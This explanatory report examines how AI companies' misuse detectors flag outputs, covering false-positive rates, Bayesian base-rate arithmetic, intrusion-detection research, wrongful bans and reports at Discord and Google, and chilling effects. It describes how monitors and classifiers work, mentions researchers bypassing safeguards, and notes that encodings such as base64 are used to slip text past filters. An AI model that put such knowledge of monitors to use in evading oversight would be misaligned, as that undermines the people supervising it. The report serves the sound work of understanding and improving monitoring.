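# When a weak detector signal justifies intrusive review of an AI output, and who must show the legitimate explanation

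## What happens when a detector flags an AI output?

Misuse monitoring means checking what AI systems write for signs that someone is using them to do harm. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Microsoft (which rents out AI models through its Azure cloud) all do this, and all use software for the first check. The software sometimes mistakenly flags film stills, routine debugging, and even an AI system's refusal to help with something dangerous. Each time, the company has to decide how far to intrude on the user, even though the flag may be false. If there is an innocent explanation, either the company has to find it before acting or the user has to provide it, perhaps only afterwards.

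### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector is an automatic classifier that scores an AI output, or a whole exchange between a user and an AI system, for signs of a problem. If the score is above the threshold at which the company wants some further step, the detector flags the output or exchange, though nobody has found any harm at that point.

OpenAI publishes a guide to its moderation models, which outside developers can use to check their own products. For each text or image, the model returns a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, and a field named "flagged" that is either true or false. The score expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, not the chance that anyone is doing harm. In the guide's example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, which is correct because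 the picture shows violence, even though no one is in danger. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block. It also warns that they may need to recalibrate policies that rely on the scores because it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so a threshold of 0.8 may catch a somewhat different set of outputs next year.

A detector can miss a harmful output (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Lowering a given detector's flagging threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide which error they consider worse.

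In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its general-release model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic explains that it deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are likely benign. It calls these requests a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. When researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted more false flags on everyday coding. It later redrew the boundary for biology so that many fewer benign requests trigger that classifier. When a detector has a wide safety margin, a flag shows only that the request did not look clearly safe, not that it looked harmful.

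A better detector sometimes makes the threshold easy to choose, but a detector can be good at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones and still raise many false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares exchanges in which a model complied with a harmful request against matching exchanges in which it refused. One monitor scored the compliant version higher in 561 of 582 pairs and tied on the other 21, yet it still flagged 79% of the refusals. This can happen because the same threshold applies to every pair. Suppose the compliant version scores 9 and the refusal 8 in one pair, and they score 6 and 5 in another. Any threshold low enough to catch the 6 also flags the refusal that scored 8.

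Whether the flags behind the 79% figure count as errors depends on what the company wants to catch. A refused exchange still contains the harmful request, and the paper acknowledges that this is grounds for a flag if the monitor is tuned to requests. The flags may be useful if the company wants to know who is asking for dangerous things, but they are false alarms if it wants to know whether the AI system produced something dangerous.

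### Weak signals and non-specific signals

A signal is weak when a flag raises the probability of harm but leaves it low. Even a fairly accurate detector can produce weak signals, because harmful outputs are rare among the outputs it scores. A signal is non-specific when the feature that triggers the flag also occurs in harmless outputs. Examples include encoded text and exploit code, which uses a software flaw to break into a system or take control of it.

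Weak signals are often also non-specific, so the two properties are easy to confuse, but either can occur alone. Exploit code is always a non-specific signal, because defenders write it as well as attackers. But when a company has already linked an account to a criminal group, a flag for exploit code on that account may leave the probability of harm very high, so the signal is not weak there. Conversely, suppose a detector looks for a feature that has no harmless use, but sometimes misreads ordinary text as containing it. If real instances are rare enough, most of its flags will be misreadings, so the flags are weak even though the feature is specific.

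Weak and non-specific signals require different kinds of further evidence. Almost any additional evidence helps with a weak signal, such as a second detector's result, the user's past behaviour, or a longer stretch of the conversation. With a non-specific signal, more evidence about the same feature doesn't help. If ten detectors correctly identify a piece of code as an exploit, the company is no closer to knowing whether anything is wrong than it was after the first. It needs the fact that distinguishes the harmful use from the harmless one, which may not be available to any detector.

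In cybersecurity, whether work is legitimate often depends on facts that aren't in the code. In a companion post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic sorts security work into four groups, from prohibited uses such as ransomware down to benign ones such as fixing known bugs. Exploit development is in the group just below the prohibited uses, "high-risk dual use", along with penetration testing (breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weak points). Anthropic describes these activities as part of the daily work of security professionals and says that what distinguishes a legitimate case is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

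### The steps that can follow a flag

A flag does not affect the user until the company acts on it. Roughly in order of severity, the responses used by large companies run from steps the user will probably never notice to one that can lead to a police visit.

The least intrusive response to a flag is a second automated check. When Microsoft's algorithms detect signs of abuse on Azure, its system may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. By default, other automated tools, including AI models, review the sample, and Microsoft says it does not store the prompts and outputs for this automated review. The check intrudes little on the user because software processes the text again and no person reads it.

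Every step above that one takes away some of the user's privacy, service or standing, and the term intrusive review covers them all. The mildest is longer storage. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat that a consumer deletes is normally removed from the company's storage within 30 days. If automated systems have flagged the chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The same periods apply to business customers, and a flag also overrides the automatic deletion of "incognito" chats. The user therefore loses the power to have a flagged conversation erased. The scores can also outlast the text by five years, and once the text is gone, nobody can check whether the flag was right.

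Staff then read the flagged material. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers assess a flagged account or conversation alongside the surrounding conversation and patterns of behaviour over time. The company uses human reviewers because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance. That seems right, but it means that reviewers read more than the detector flagged. For example, a reviewer checking a flagged block of code may also read what the user wrote about a divorce twenty lines earlier.

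Companies limit who may look. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to organisations that previously had Anthropic store nothing, no employee can read retained conversations by default. A flag can give a small set of approved reviewers controlled access, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Microsoft's reviewers retrieve flagged prompts by request number and need a manager's approval. These limits reduce the loss of confidentiality but do not eliminate it, and the loss cannot be undone once someone has read a conversation. Human review also has a benefit, because the reviewer is often the first person able to notice that nothing is wrong.

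Users lose service when a detector blocks their request or sends it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic by default re-runs it on a less capable Opus model and shows a notice. (OpenAI's guide *Cyber Safety* describes similar rerouting for an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.) If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model takes in, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block. Anthropic charges for any part of an answer produced before a block, and in biology and two other categories it charges even when the block comes before any output.

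Interruptions matter more when the AI system is carrying out a long task on its own. Before releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that safety checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor for unauthorised behaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action and then continue. If a developer is using the model through OpenAI's API, the task just stops instead.

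Ranking a blocked request above reading by staff is debatable. A programmer with a deadline would mind the block more, but a person who has confided something intimate would much rather go without an answer than have an employee read the conversation. The steps on the ladder also need not happen in order. A block takes effect in seconds, long before any employee could open the conversation, and a company can go straight to a high step.

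Suspension takes away the whole service. Companies describe it as uncommon. OpenAI, for example, says that it typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans accounts only in very limited circumstances. A warning leaves the account working, but OpenAI says that continued violations after one may lead to restrictions or permanent deactivation, so a mistaken warning can lead to a harsher penalty if the user is wrongly flagged again. *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI's statement of its enforcement rules, lists past or repeat violations among the factors that decide the penalty. When the company bans someone for violence, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

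The most serious response is a report to the police. OpenAI first sends cases with signs of serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation, and it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to ...". Most of its enforcement involves only the company and the user, but a report passes the matter to people with powers of search and arrest. OpenAI can restore an account it closed by mistake. If it makes a mistaken report, it can tell the police, but it cannot undo what they have already done with the information.

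### Two cases

The rest of this report uses two invented cases. In both, a detector flags an output, the user has done nothing wrong, and the signal is non-specific.

In case A, a user asks a chatbot to put a short message into base64, a standard way of writing data as printable characters. In base64, "Hello" becomes "SGVsbG8=". Email programs use it to send attachments, but people also use encodings like it to slip forbidden text past filters, so a detector correctly flags the output as encoded text. The user's request, a line or two above the flagged output, explains the encoding but not what the message says. Base64 has no key and anyone can decode it, so the company already has everything a checker needs.

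In case B, a client has hired a security tester to try to break into the client's own servers. The tester finds a flaw and asks an AI system for code that exploits it, to prove that the flaw is real. A detector flags the code as an exploit, and again it is correct. This time the explanation lies outside the conversation, in a contract that names the systems the tester may attack and the dates the permission covers. The company cannot verify that permission by rereading the conversation, because an intruder could also type "I have authorisation".

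Case B is close to everyday practice. Anthropic says Claude may block exploit validation and authorised penetration testing. Professionals can apply to its *Cyber Verification Program* for fewer interruptions by describing who they are and what they do.

The cases leave two questions open. The first is whether a given flag, such as a run of base64 or a working exploit, is enough for a company to keep the text for two years, let an employee read it, or cut the user off. The second is who must bring up the legitimate explanation. In case A the company could find it without asking anyone, but in case B only the tester knows that the contract exists.

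## How likely is a flagged output to be harmful?

Whether a run of base64 or a working exploit justifies intrusive review depends partly on how likely a flagged output is to be harmful. When harmful outputs are rare, a flag from even an accurate detector can be weak evidence of harm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged output is harmful.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of harm are the number of harmful outputs divided by the number of harmless ones, so a probability of 1 in 10 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9.

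Write P(H) for the share of outputs that are harmful (the base rate) and P(F | H) for the share of harmful outputs that the detector flags (the detection rate). The share of all outputs that are both harmful and flagged is then P(H) × P(F | H). In the same way, the share that are harmless and flagged is P(not H) × P(F | not H), where the last factor is the false-positive rate. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of harm among flagged outputs:

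P(H | F) / P(not H | F) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(F | H) / P(F | not H)]

The odds that a flagged output is harmful equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a harmful output than a harmless one.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100 harmful outputs and 999,900 harmless ones. The detector catches 90% of the harmful outputs and flags 1% of the rest, which yields 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones. The precision, or share of flagged outputs that are harmful, is 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%. The odds form gives the same answer. The odds of harm start at 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%) gives odds of about 1 to 111 after a flag.

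The flag raises the probability of harm about 90-fold, but only to 0.9%, because it started at 0.01%. Whether 0.9% is enough to justify having someone read the conversation depends on the downsides of reading it and of missing real harm, which can't be calculated from Bayes' rule.

### Which of the numbers matters most

The table keeps the million outputs and changes one number at a time from the first row.

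| Base rate | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
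| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% barely changes the precision, because it multiplies the odds that a flagged output is harmful by only 1.1. The base rate and the false-positive rate matter far more. Making harm ten times more common has almost the same effect as making false flags ten times rarer. As a rule of thumb, most flags are false when the false-positive rate is higher than the base rate.

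A company can lower the false-positive rate by building a better detector or raising the threshold. It has little control over how many of its users mean harm, but it can point the detector at accounts where harm is more common, such as those already linked to a criminal group.

### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

The same problem arises in computer security, where intrusion detection systems monitor the records of a computer or network for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit these systems more than failure to recognise attacks does. The base-rate fallacy means judging a positive result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is.

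He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. If ten records count as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless events. The site then gets two true alarms and about one false alarm a day, so 66% of alarms are true. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure drops only to 58%. But if the detector raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless events, a rate that would look excellent in most test reports, there are about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so only 2% of alarms are true.

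In a longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared published test results with his required false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high. A few came close, including the best performer in an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, though he thought it unclear whether they would do as well in the field. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption. He concluded that intrusion detection is harder than people had thought, but said that nobody had shown it to be impossible.

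Axelsson also acknowledged that he gave little argument for his choice of unit, the ten-record event. The choice of unit matters a great deal for AI outputs. Suppose a detector scores single messages and each harmless message has an independent 1% chance of being flagged. A harmless conversation of 50 messages then has about a 40% chance of containing at least one flagged message. A 1% false-positive rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says whether it means 1% of messages, conversations or accounts.

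*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that false-alarm rates had improved at best tenfold in the two decades since Axelsson wrote, while the volume of data had grown by much more. Erbacher calculated that a large network with a false-positive rate of 0.37% would need about 37,000 analysts on every shift. That figure depends on treating every network packet as a separate item to check, and he concedes that the problem is smaller when a detector scores whole sessions.

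He also complains that some researchers use "false alarm rate" for the share of harmless items that get flagged, while others use it for the share of flags that are false. In the invented example above, the first is 1% and the second is 99%. Anyone told that a detector has a 1% false alarm rate needs to know which is meant.

Other researchers have looked for ways to use weak alarms without acting on each one. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules based on waiting, because acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined large numbers of weak alerts at a company with over 50,000 employees, and their model detected all 592 attacks with only two false positives. That result comes from one company and can only cover attacks that somebody had identified. Still, it is good evidence that a system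 can work even when each alert has low precision, provided that the alerts add information to one another.

### Why test scores flatter a non-specific signal

The arithmetic so far assumes that the detector's error rates are the same in use as in testing. For a non-specific signal, such as a flag for exploit code, they will often differ.

A test can mislead if harmful examples are much more common in it than in actual use. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40% of the items were attacks. On such a set, the invented detector (90% detection, 1% false positives) would have a precision of 98%. In use, where 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, the same error rates give a precision of 0.9%. A reader can correct for this by recalculating precision from the error rates and the share of harmful outputs in use.

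Such a correction is impossible when the harmless examples are too easy, because then the false-positive rate itself is wrong. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) introduces HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts, and reports that it flags fewer than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven collections. HERALD flagged nothing in two of them, one of school arithmetic problems and one of coding problems. It flagged 3% to 6% of the prompts in Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, depending on the language model it was built on. Penetration testers' requests rarely resemble school arithmetic, so HERALD's score on these collections is weak evidence of how often it would flag the tester in case B.

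False-positive rates can be far higher when the harmless material is closer to what the detector is meant to catch. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations between people and AI companions. Their false-positive rates on the harmless conversations ranged from 3% to 90%, with GPT-5.4 at 26% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 23%. These detectors differ from HERALD and do a different job, so the test data alone does not explain the gap. Still, it would be rash to assume that a rate measured on arithmetic carries over to intimate conversation.

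A test that leaves out a small group of unusual users can seriously underestimate the false-positive rate. Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary harmless outputs, and the test set contains only those. In real use, 2% of harmless outputs go to security testers, novelists and biologists, and the detector flags half of these. The overall false-positive rate is then about 2%, twice the test result, and the precision in the invented example falls from 0.9% to under 0.5%. Those users' outputs account for just over half of all false flags. A company could truthfully report a false-positive rate of 2% even if the rate for its security testers was 50%.

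This can happen even if the detector makes no mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it recognises exploit code perfectly, and that exploit code appears in half of all harmful outputs but only 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs in general traffic. The likelihood ratio is then 500, so a flag on a random user's output is strong evidence of harm. Among professional testers, perhaps one harmless output in five contains exploit code. The ratio for them is only 2.5, so a flag is almost no evidence of harm.

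Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks, see this constantly. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 practitioners from seven centres for *99% False Positives* and found that most so-called false positives were "benign triggers", alarms that correctly detected something with a legitimate explanation. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues then counted benign triggers at a US supercomputing centre. Of 14.4 million alerts between December 2020 and July 2022, at least 49% were benign triggers, 27% came from failed attacks, and only 1,114, about 0.01%, came from successful attacks. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%.

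In 1999, Axelsson advised against any rule with even a remote chance of triggering on harmless activity, including kinds nobody had thought of yet. This advice would rule out a flag for exploit code altogether. It is probably too strict, since general rules also catch attacks that specific rules miss. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules matching a stand-in for the attack, or a generalised feature of it, created significantly more needless work for analysts. It concluded that designers have to trade specificity against coverage.

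### Ten flags can be worth no more than one

If flags are independent, waiting for more of them can make a company much more confident that an account is harmful. Suppose 1 in 10,000 accounts is harmful and each flag has a likelihood ratio of 90, meaning that it multiplies the odds of harm by 90. The probability of harm is then 0.9% after one flag, 45% after two, and over 98% after three.

Independence here means that, among harmless accounts, a first flag does not make a second more likely. That is plausible if the detector sometimes misreads ordinary text at random. It is false when a single lawful cause produces all the flags. The tester in case B will ask for exploit code again tomorrow because the contract runs for another two weeks, and the user in case A may have a script that encodes 200 messages.

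The likelihood ratio for a second flag should compare harmful and harmless accounts that already have one flag. Suppose half of the harmless accounts with one flag got it through random error, and the other half have an ongoing lawful reason that triggers the detector every time. About 50% of these harmless accounts will be flagged again, compared with 90% of the harmful ones. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 instead of 90, and raises the probability of harm from 0.9% to 1.6%. After that, nearly all the harmless accounts still being flagged have an ongoing lawful reason, so further flags add no evidence of harm.

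In *Using Root Cause Analysis to Handle Intrusion Detection Alarms*, Julisch (2003) found that a few dozen root causes generally account for over 90% of the alarms in a log, and that most of them keep causing alarms until somebody removes them. He gives the example of a popular web server whose faulty networking software sets off an alarm every time the server answers a visitor. An analyst learns nothing more from the thousandth of these alarms than from the first. When analysts dealt with root causes instead of single alarms, the later alarm load fell by 70% on average.

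A version of case B occurred at the supercomputing centre, where authorised penetration tests and compliance audits by outside vendors set off 2.7 million alerts, nearly a fifth of the total. Counting alerts would have made these vendors look like by far the worst attackers on the network. Alerts tied to successful attacks were also clustered, with 1,101 of the 1,114 coming from a single break-in.

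So when one account has many flags, reviewers should check whether they share a cause. A flag based on different evidence, such as whether the target belongs to the tester's client, can still change the odds of harm substantially. The same caution applies to penalties for repeat violations, which OpenAI's enforcement rules allow. Repetition can justify a harsher penalty if someone has confirmed each violation, but unreviewed flags from one lawful job count as only one unresolved concern.

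### Estimating the base rate

All of these calculations need a base rate of harm, which a company cannot take directly from its records. Counting flags badly overstates the rate. In the invented example, the detector flags 1% of outputs, a hundred times the true rate of harm. Counting only the cases that reviewers confirm leaves out the harmful outputs that the detector missed.

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is a random audit, in which people label a random sample of outputs whether or not a detector flagged them. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. They were looking for users at risk of suicide or self-injury rather than for misuse, but the same statistics apply. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the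 detector had scored them, and found six true cases, a base rate of 1%.

The detector, a language model acting as a judge, had flagged all six true cases, along with five of the other 594. Its false-positive rate was therefore 0.8% and its precision 55%. Precision is higher here than in the earlier examples mainly because people who talk to a mental-health chatbot are more likely than most to be at risk. If only 1 conversation in 10,000 were a true case, a detector with the same error rates would have a precision of about 1%.

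Six cases are also too few to estimate the base rate or the judge's detection rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the base rate is about 0.4% to 2.2%. The judge caught all six cases, but the interval for its detection rate is 54% to 100%.

If an audit finds no cases in *n* results, the "rule of three" puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at about 3/*n*. That limit is the rate *p* at which there would still be a 5% chance of finding no cases. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Stamatis and colleagues applied the rule to conversations in which a person at risk got no crisis resources. They found none in 600, so the true rate could still be as high as 0.5%.

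An upper limit of 0.5% on the base rate is close to useless when misuse is rare. The invented detector would have a precision of 31% at that base rate and 0.9% at 1 in 10,000, and a clean audit of 600 outputs is compatible with both. If 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 600 will contain no harmful output 94% of the time. A company would need about 30,000 clean results to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000. If people do the labelling, measuring the base rate this well is itself a large intrusion, because they must read about 30,000 outputs that nobody had reason to suspect.

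A company can learn more from each label by sampling suspicious outputs more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example from software checking in which 2% of items are defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, and missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A sample with 40 defects would give a much more stable rate, but the tester must then reweight the sample so that defects count for 2% again. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) corrects for uneven sampling by weighting each item by one over its chance of selection.

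Reweighting cannot make up for a small sample of the unflagged outputs, though. In the invented example, ten of the 989,911 unflagged outputs are harmful. If reviewers label 1,000 of the unflagged outputs, each label stands for about 990. They will almost certainly find no harmful outputs, but if they find one, their estimate for the whole group will be about 990.

There is also a way to estimate the base rate from the flag rate, by subtracting the flags that one would expect by mistake. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard formula, which dates from Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

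base rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With the invented numbers, this is (1.0089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.01%, the correct answer. But if the company mistakenly uses a false-positive rate of 0.9%, the formula gives 0.12%, about twelve times the true rate. If it uses 1.1%, the result is negative. For rare harms, the method works only if the company knows the false-positive rate to within a small fraction of the base rate. *Measuring the Prevalence* also recommends measuring the error rates on samples drawn in the same way as the main sample, because a convenient set of test examples can give the wrong rates.

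Researchers can occasionally measure a detector's false-positive rate on examples that are certain to be harmless. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which estimates how many scientific papers language models have written, takes its rate from papers of 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Misuse monitoring has no such period, because people have misused chatbots more or less from the start.

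A low count of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that harm is rare, because the detector may miss many cases. Across 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They found them only because the judge, which is separate from that classifier, had flagged them. In 77 of the 80, the chatbot had offered crisis resources anyway. One user had invented a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm, and the classifier did not trigger on messages written only in that code. At the supercomputing centre, network alerts did not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Staff learned of those 4 from account owners or other sources.

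## What do false alarms cost users and reviewers?

In the invented example, a million outputs produce 90 true flags and 9,999 false ones. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, review takes about 840 hours, or more than nine hours for each harmful output found. Each user whose output is falsely flagged also loses some privacy, and perhaps a few minutes if the system pauses. Halving the false flags would roughly halve both the review time and the losses to these users.

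Other harms fall heavily on a few people. Suppose one false flag in a thousand ends in a wrongful ban. Of 9,999 falsely flagged users, about ten lose their accounts, and the rest may never learn that a detector flagged them. The average harm per false flag looks tiny, even though those ten users are seriously harmed. A company can reduce this harm by fixing the steps that turn a flag into a ban, even if it doesn't improve its detector.

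### Discord's wrongful bans

Those later steps failed at Discord, a chat platform with more than 200 million monthly users. According to a company statement quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026), Discord wrongly banned about 8,200 accounts between May and early July 2026, and another 200 over a single weekend. Press reports focused on pictures containing grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft screenshots. But Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, attributed only the 200 weekend bans to grid-like images and about 8,000 earlier ones to other harmless pictures, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*.

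Discord's system flags uploaded images that look similar to known harmful material. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes perceptual hashing, a common method for this kind of matching. The software turns an image grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and gives each square a value based on how bright it is compared with its neighbours. Together, the values work like a fingerprint that changes little when the picture is slightly altered. This process discards much of the detail, which may be why a chessboard could resemble harmful material, though Discord has not confirmed that it uses this method.

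Discord said it expects false matches, so its staff review flagged content before the company takes any action. During the review, the system should only block the user from uploading, but a bug made it ban the account instead. The same bug then stopped the system from lifting the ban automatically after staff had cleared the user. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) also records this sequence.

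According to Discord, the human reviewers did their job. The failures came before and after their review, when software applied the temporary restriction and was supposed to lift it. A company that measured only how often its reviewers decided correctly could get an excellent result while thousands of cleared users stayed locked out, so it would also need to check that cleared accounts work again.

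Discord's bans affected about 1 in 24,000 monthly users. Dellinger (2026) reported in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* that one user said Discord had permanently suspended them for child sexual abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot. Discord says it has restored everyone's account, but users disputed this in a note attached to its statement on X.

The Discord incident doesn't show how often AI companies make this mistake, because Discord's detector checks pictures that people upload, not text that an AI system writes. But the fault had little to do with pictures. Any company that automatically restricts accounts while staff review a flag needs software to apply and remove the restriction, and either step can fail.

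### The father whom Google reported

Discord's detector misread harmless pictures, whereas in an earlier case Google's detector recognised roughly what was in pictures taken for an innocent purpose. *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*, Kashmir Hill's 2022 article in the *New York Times*, describes a San Francisco father she called Mark. In February 2021, he photographed his son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account, where an AI classifier flagged them as possible child abuse material.

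Google disabled Mark's account two days after he took the pictures. He lost his email, contacts, stored family photographs and phone number, because Google was also his phone company. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused. Google had meanwhile reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained warrants for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not reach Mark because his phone number and email no longer worked. Google still refused to restore the account after the police had cleared him.

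A person at Google had reviewed the material before the company reported it, but the review didn't protect Mark. As in case B, the flagged material didn't include the facts that mattered, which here were the nurse's request and the doctor's diagnosis.

Hill found another father, in Houston, who had been through much the same thing. The two cases show how much harm one such mistake can do, though not how common these mistakes are. One decision caused several losses because the same company held Mark's correspondence, photographs and phone line. A person banned from a chatbot usually loses less, though this may change as people let AI systems manage their email and documents.

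### German figures on platform tips

Police records give a better idea of how many reports from platforms turn out not to involve a crime. American technology companies report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US clearing house. NCMEC forwards the reports that concern Germany to the Bundeskriminalamt (BKA), the German federal police.

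In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 of these tips and found 106,353 of them criminally relevant under German law, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025). The other 99,375, or 48%, were not.

The share of irrelevant tips seems to have been similar or slightly higher in 2025. In the BKA's *Keine Entwarnung* (2026), the agency's president counted over 100,000 criminally relevant tips for 2025 but gave no total. Security.NL's *Duitse politie* reports that the police classed most of that year's tips as irrelevant. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against scanning private messages, puts the number of irrelevant tips at 113,000. If both counts are right, up to 53% of the tips were irrelevant. For spring 2026, *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* describes more than 500 tips a day, slightly more than half of them relevant.

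These percentages are close to a measure of precision, and a precision of about 50% is far higher than the 0.9% in the invented example. They are not detector error rates, because some tips come from members of the public and some images may be illegal in the United States but legal in Germany. They also don't show how many harmless files the companies scanned without flagging. Even at about 50% precision, companies sent nearly 100,000 tips about lawful material to the police in one year. Breyer objects that this material includes private photographs and chats.

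The main argument against a stricter filter is that it might discard tips that would have led the police to an abuser, even though it would spare many innocent people. Criminally relevant tips rose from 89,336 in 2023 to 106,353 in 2024, and they already help the police solve a considerable share of cases, according to a Bundestag (2025) paper. Not every relevant tip is about an adult offender, however. The BKA says that minors make up about half the suspects in offences involving sexual images of children and adolescents, and that many pass on pictures without thinking.

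Police can also send mistaken reports to companies. In June 2026 the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography, but the material was two legal YouTube videos. According to Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, the police had evidently not checked the videos and admitted the mistake only after journalists asked about it. A company would normally treat a police report as strong evidence, but if nobody at the police has checked the material, the report may be no more reliable than the original flag.

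### Do people avoid lawful topics when they feel watched?

Monitoring can also affect people no detector flags. Someone who expects a stranger to read their questions about bombs or drugs may decide not to ask, even for a school essay. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record.

Most of the evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months around the revelations. Views fell by about a fifth, and their trend changed from rising before June 2013 to declining afterwards. People appear to have avoided these articles even though reading them is lawful.

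The decline could have other causes. Interest in terrorism depends on the news, and a single event can distort the figures for a group of only 48 articles. Penney compared these articles with others on less sensitive subjects, which had no similar drop, but this can't rule out every other change in the summer of 2013 as a cause. View counts also don't show who stopped reading, or whether they found the information elsewhere.

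Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used Google searches instead, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They asked people to rate how likely search terms were to get someone into trouble with the US government. After the revelations, searches for the terms with high ratings fell in several countries. This design links the drop more convincingly to fear of the government because it compares sensitive terms with less sensitive ones over the same period. But it depends on ratings by people who may not have resembled the searchers.

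Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) showed some of its 255 participants, chosen at random, a notice about government monitoring, and then asked how willing they would be to discuss a US military campaign on Facebook. Among people who thought monitoring was justified, those who saw the notice were less willing to speak when they believed that most others disagreed with them. Because of the random assignment, the notice probably caused the difference, but participants only predicted what they would do. The effect also depended on their opinions, so the study doesn't show that monitoring silences everyone.

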